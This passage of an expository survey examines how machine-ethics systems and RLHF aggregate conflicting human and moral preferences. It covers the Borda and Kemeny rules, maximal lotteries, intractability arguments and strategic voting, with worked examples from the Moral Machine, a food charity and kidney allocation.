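A newer planner handles moral theories that do not all use numbers. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, test it on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery and perhaps die, or steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself.

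The planner first discards every policy if another does at least as well on every theory and better on at least one. It then checks the possible outcomes of each remaining policy. An outcome counts against a policy if, under some theory, another policy could have turned out better and also had a better expected result. A risk that was worth taking therefore doesn't count against a policy just because it ended badly. The planner chooses the policy least likely to have an outcome that counts against it. Designers can rank some theories above others, but the method does not use credences.

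When Hal's and Carla's interests ranked equally, the planner had Hal steal, and adding an equally ranked ban on theft did not change this. When Carla's interests ranked first, the planner had him wait. The problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. But the search still visited at least 84% of the combinations, so it saved little work. A policy can have exponentially many possible histories, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* recommends the algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

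## Which rules do systems that learn from many people use?

Developers of systems that combine many people's moral views rarely use a voting rule that is hard to compute. Most use the Borda rule. Some chose it deliberately, while others may not know they use it, because the standard way of training a language model on human comparisons has roughly the same effect. When developers explain their choice, computing time is seldom the main reason.

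### One model for 1.3 million voters

The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every available action kills someone. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make such decisions itself.

The system first learns a model of each voter, which describes an option by features such as the number of victims and their age, gender and species. The voter's average utility for the option is a weighted sum of these features, and the system estimates the weights from the voter's choices. The model adds random noise to this average to account for inconsistent answers. The system then averages all the voters' weights into a single summary model, because a car could not evaluate 1.3 million models in time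 during an emergency.

The summary model gives every possible ranking of the options a probability, which Noothigattu and colleagues treat as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Applying a voting rule directly to all these rankings could take far too long, so the researchers use a property called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b has at least as many voters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the summary model, each option swap-dominates every option with a lower average utility.

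They then prove that the option with the highest average utility wins or ties under any rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. To see why, suppose that b won and a did not, although a swap-dominates b. Wherever a ranking with a above b has more voters than the same ranking with the two exchanged, take the surplus voters and move b up to just below a, then move a down to where b was. These changes only help b and hurt a, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the new votes are the old votes with a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now elect a and not b, which is a contradiction. At run time, the car therefore only has to compute one weighted sum for each option and choose the option with the largest.

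Even Kemeny's rule would be easy to compute here. If a swap-dominates b, at least half of the voters prefer a to b, so sorting the options by average utility never contradicts a majority. The summary also removes the Borda rule's fault in the party example, where cancelling an option that nobody would choose changed the winner. But it achieves both by discarding information about the real voters, who may have majority cycles that a model with one average utility per option cannot represent.

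Averaging the weights is itself an aggregation rule, and swap-dominance does not justify it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises an analysis of a population split into a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, in which averaging gives the minority its preferred option less often than its size would suggest. Suppose 70% of voters care only about saving more lives and 30% care only about sparing people who obey the law. If the options differ randomly on these two features, the averaged model picks the minority's preferred option in about 26% of the dilemmas that divide the groups. If the groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions (150 degrees apart), the share falls to about 13%. Under a majority vote on each dilemma, the minority would lose every time. The same is true of every Condorcet extension, because with only two options they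 all amount to a majority vote.

### Virtual voters at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. On a busy day, each dispatcher has to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff on a system that recommends where each donation should go. Twenty-three people took part at first, and 15 completed every individual session.

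The system learned a model of each participant's views from their choices between pairs of recipients, or the participant set the model directly by scoring features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With 23 models and 300 recipients, this takes 6,900 scores and some sorting. In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

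*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the main technical argument for the choice of rule, which concerns prediction errors. The models correctly predict about 90% of their owners' pairwise choices, so the predicted votes are slightly wrong. Kahng and colleagues want a rule whose result on the predicted votes is likely to match its result on the true ones. Speed does not explain the choice, because a dispatcher can wait a few seconds, and integer programming often finds Kemeny rankings of several hundred options in that time.

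They prove that the Borda rule has this property. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that no rule has a comparable guarantee if it follows the pairwise majorities whenever these form no cycle. Kemeny's rule therefore lacks the guarantee, as do rules that are easy to compute, such as Copeland's and ranked pairs.

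For example, suppose there are ten recipients, and 54% of voters rank A first and B second, while the other 46% rank B first and A last. A beats every other recipient, so Kemeny's rule puts A first. Suppose also that the models order neighbouring recipients correctly 90% of the time and hardly ever confuse recipients that are far apart. Then only about 49% of the predicted votes favour A over B (90% of 54%), and with enough voters Kemeny's rule will almost certainly put B first. The errors don't cancel out because nearly all of them affect A's supporters, who rank A and B next to each other, while B's supporters rank them far apart.

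The Borda rule is stable in this case because it puts B first on the true votes too. It does not protect the majority's favourite from prediction errors, since it never elected that option. So the theorem is a good reason to use the Borda rule only if one already accepts the rule's results. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their positive and negative results are not directly comparable, because Borda scores and majority margins measure different things.

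In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda rule never reversed the order of two options when voters broadly agreed and the models ordered at least 77% of neighbouring pairs correctly. With more noise it made errors, but mostly between options with similar scores. The rule is also easy to explain. A dispatcher who clicks on a recommendation sees its average place in each stakeholder group's rankings. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests similar Borda votes for AI systems built from models that different groups contribute, but does not implement them.

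### Two studies with few options

Another experiment, reported in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), used the Moral Machine data to set up a version of the moral parliament. It took 51,122 people who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas and measured how often their choices fitted each of six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. It then divided 100 delegates among the principles according to these figures. Under the Borda rule, a delegate could give each option 1, 0 or −1 points. The study compared this rule with a majority vote and with My Favourite Theory by counting how many principles each method respected or violated.

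The Borda rule seemed to do well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas and depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the principles. Each dilemma also had only two options, and the Borda and Kemeny rules always agree when there are only two, so the experiment cannot help anyone choose between them.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does compute Kemeny rankings. It compares people's choices between kidney patients with those of several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. In one experiment, patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which gives eight types of patient and 28 pairs. The researchers put every pair to each model 30 times and treated the runs as voters. Eight options have only 40,320 possible rankings, so a computer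 can check them all in a fraction of a second.

For most of the models, the Kemeny ranking matched the Borda ranking, which orders patients by win rate, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku the two differed. The Borda ranking placed a healthy young patient who drank often above an old patient with cancer who drank rarely. The Kemeny ranking reversed these two, which put every light drinker above every heavy drinker. Whether the model seems to give drinking strict priority over age therefore depends on the voting rule. The rankings only describe the models' priorities, and nobody used them to allocate kidneys.

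| System | Data | Rule | Work for each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people | Average the voters' weights, then take the highest utility | One sum per option |
| Lee and colleagues | Models of up to 23 stakeholders | Borda | A few thousand scores |
| *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* | 51,122 people, represented by 100 delegates | Borda, with two options | 200 scores |
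| Dickerson and colleagues | 30 runs of each language model | Kemeny, with eight options | At most 40,320 rankings |

### Human feedback as a Borda count

Far more people are affected by the voting rule hidden in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring y to z is

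P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale of quality, and training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. When annotators want different things, the result is a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that this compromise follows the Borda rule.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best-fitting rewards, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the fit. This requires that

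average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z),

where both averages run over the responses z that annotators might compare with y, and P(y ≻ z) is now the actual share of annotators who prefer y. The right side is the share of its comparisons that y wins, which is its Borda score on a different scale. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises. So a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

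Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, as the two theories did in the party example. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward.

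The language model's training can magnify such a gap. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the response's reward and a larger β gives reward more weight. With β = 10, a gap of 0.30 multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 20.

The result also depends on which responses the developers sample. In this example, A has a higher Borda score than B if fewer than 20% of the sampled responses are versions of C, and a lower score if more than 20% are. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of paraphrases can determine which of two other answers scores higher, even if no annotator changes their mind. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models get better at producing variants.

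Many developers try to remove noise before training by replacing the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, and A then comes first.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and must generalise to new responses, so they follow the Borda rule only approximately. Restricting the scores a model can give can also cause failures that the Borda rule does not have. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if rewards must be weighted sums of features, standard training can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. They also designed polynomial-time rules that avoid this.

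### Lotteries instead of rankings

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different rule, which gives each response a probability instead of a place in a ranking. The probabilities p(x) must satisfy

Σ p(x) × δ(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y,

where the sum runs over all responses x and δ(x, y) is the majority margin of x over y. So no response beats the lottery on average. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. If there is none, the lottery divides the probability among several responses.

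In the Hiring Decision, A beats B by 4 votes, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 4. The maximal lottery gives A a 20% chance of getting the job and B and C a 40% chance each. Against A, for example, B loses by 4 and C wins by 4, which cancel out because B and C are equally likely. Kemeny's rule always chooses C.

Linear programming finds a maximal lottery in polynomial time, even when the majorities contain many cycles. Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because it requires choosing which majorities to override, whereas a lottery can leave the cycles as they are. The drawback is that the outcome is random, which would be hard to defend to a job applicant but is less of a problem for a language model, whose responses are already partly random.

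Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so developers cannot solve the linear program directly. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead trains the model towards the equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to produce the response that annotators prefer. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

Cycles may be common in this setting. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how annotators' preferences vary, the probability of having no Condorcet winner approaches 1 as the number of responses grows for a fixed number of annotators. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium has to mix several responses.

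However, a maximal lottery protects minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators share a favourite response, that response gets all the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore proposes a method that makes the model's behaviour reflect the size of each group in the population.

### Is it harder to serve more people?

Some researchers argue that aligning an AI system with a whole population is intractable whatever rule it uses. In *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF faces a trilemma, because no method can be representative, robust and computationally tractable all at once. They call a method representative if it estimates, to within ε, how much the population values the system's behaviour on average. They call it robust if that average stays above a minimum under nearly all disturbances, such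 as corrupted data or a change in how people use the system.

For a global population, with ε below 0.01 and a failure probability below 0.001, they give a lower bound on the number of operations that grows as 2^d, where d is the number of context dimensions. Fifty yes-or-no features produce about 10¹⁵ contexts. They estimate that current systems use between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, while representing the whole world would take at least 10 million.

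The exponential factor comes from the number of contexts. The number of people matters little, because if values range from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people usually gives the average to within 0.01, whether the population is a million or eight billion. A system that served one person in 2^50 unrelated contexts would face the same exponential factor. The factor arises only if the contexts are unrelated, or nearly so. The Moral Machine system needs only a few dozen answers from each voter because it assumes that the same weights apply in every dilemma. This assumption may be wrong, but learning is possible only if some such pattern holds.

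Sahoo and colleagues' definition of representativeness also has a weakness, because a system can estimate the average perfectly and still behave in a way that a minority detests. They suggest ways around the trilemma, such as protecting a core of about 30 values based on human rights, or testing against 100 realistic disturbances instead of every conceivable one.

Aran Nayebi (2025) analyzed how much information agents have to exchange before they agree, approximately and with high probability, on a set of objectives. When there are enough agents or objectives, they have to exchange a lot of information even if every agent has unlimited computing power.

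Neither difficulty resembles the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule. Peters and Madarasi proved in 2026 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even for three voters whose complete rankings are known, but the hardness disappears when there are only five options. Switching to the Borda rule also removes the hardness, but it does not reduce the number of contexts a system must handle or the number of people it must consult.

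### Who decides how to count?

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with conflicting human feedback. In an earlier paper, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, Conitzer and others argued that combining many people's moral views may produce a better system than following any one person's, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". Another reason to use social choice theory is that developers who train a model on pooled comparisons already use a voting rule, as the results on RLHF show, so they may as well choose it deliberately.

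Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical, arguing that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Designers first have to make ethical decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because it would need the answers before it could consult anyone.

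Whose views count, known as standing, may matter most. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. A farm robot that learns only from people might continue to mistreat livestock. How views are measured can matter as much. A car will learn different preferences from an environmentalist's fast driving than from her answers to a questionnaire. Studies of how much people discount the future have found annual rates from −6% to infinity, partly because they used different methods.

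Baum concludes that the case for social choice is weaker than it looks, and that designers should concentrate on these decisions. He also denies that designers can avoid moral commitments by arguing that individual mistakes cancel out, because calling one result better than another already assumes a moral standard. But he accepts that designers who build in their own moral theory face similar problems, such as whether to count future generations. He is therefore objecting to treating a vote as neutral, and Conitzer and colleagues can accept most of his argument.

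The food charity faced all three decisions. The people who ate the donated food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients had little experience of how the service worked and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. How participants built their models may have influenced the views that the models recorded. The stakeholders themselves decided how much weight to give each group. Replacing the Borda rule with Kemeny's would not have given the clients more influence.

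Somebody also chooses the options that people judge. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The Moral Machine, for example, offered two outcomes for each dilemma, but Feffer points out that a real car might be able to warn the pedestrians or use an emergency brake.

### Can hardness deter strategic voting?

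People, unlike moral theories, can lie about their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that has no dictator and no element of chance. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that computational hardness might discourage lying, since voters may give up and tell the truth if finding a useful lie is NP-hard.

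Computational hardness gives little protection against manipulation when there are few options. Suppose someone wants to manipulate a Kemeny vote on eight options and knows how everyone else will vote. There are 40,320 possible ballots, and computing the result of each takes about 16,000 steps, so a laptop can try them all in a few seconds. With more options, voters can use the same solver that the organisers use to compute the result. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular vote may still be easy to manipulate. Not knowing how other people will vote is probably a greater obstacle than computing time.

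Some lies take no computation. In the example with three responses, the 60% of annotators who prefer A can make it win instead of B under the Borda rule by falsely ranking the responses A, C, B. Under Kemeny's rule, A wins without any lie because a majority prefers it to each of the others, so this result doesn't depend on the rule being hard to compute.

The averaged Moral Machine model is just as easy to manipulate. Suppose again that 70% of voters care only about the number of lives and 30% only about obeying the law. If the majority reports a weight of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for obeying the law, the weights on obeying the law cancel out, and the averaged model depends only on the number of lives. Feffer reports that such lies can form a stable equilibrium if the majority is large enough and the two groups' true preferences are similar enough. Majority members do not have to coordinate,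 because each gains by exaggerating.

Feffer also discusses a rule that removes the incentive to lie by picking one voter at random and following that voter's model. Lying can only make a voter's own model worse. A minority of 30% decides the outcome 30% of the time. The rule requires almost no computation, but people may not want a stranger's views to decide the outcome.
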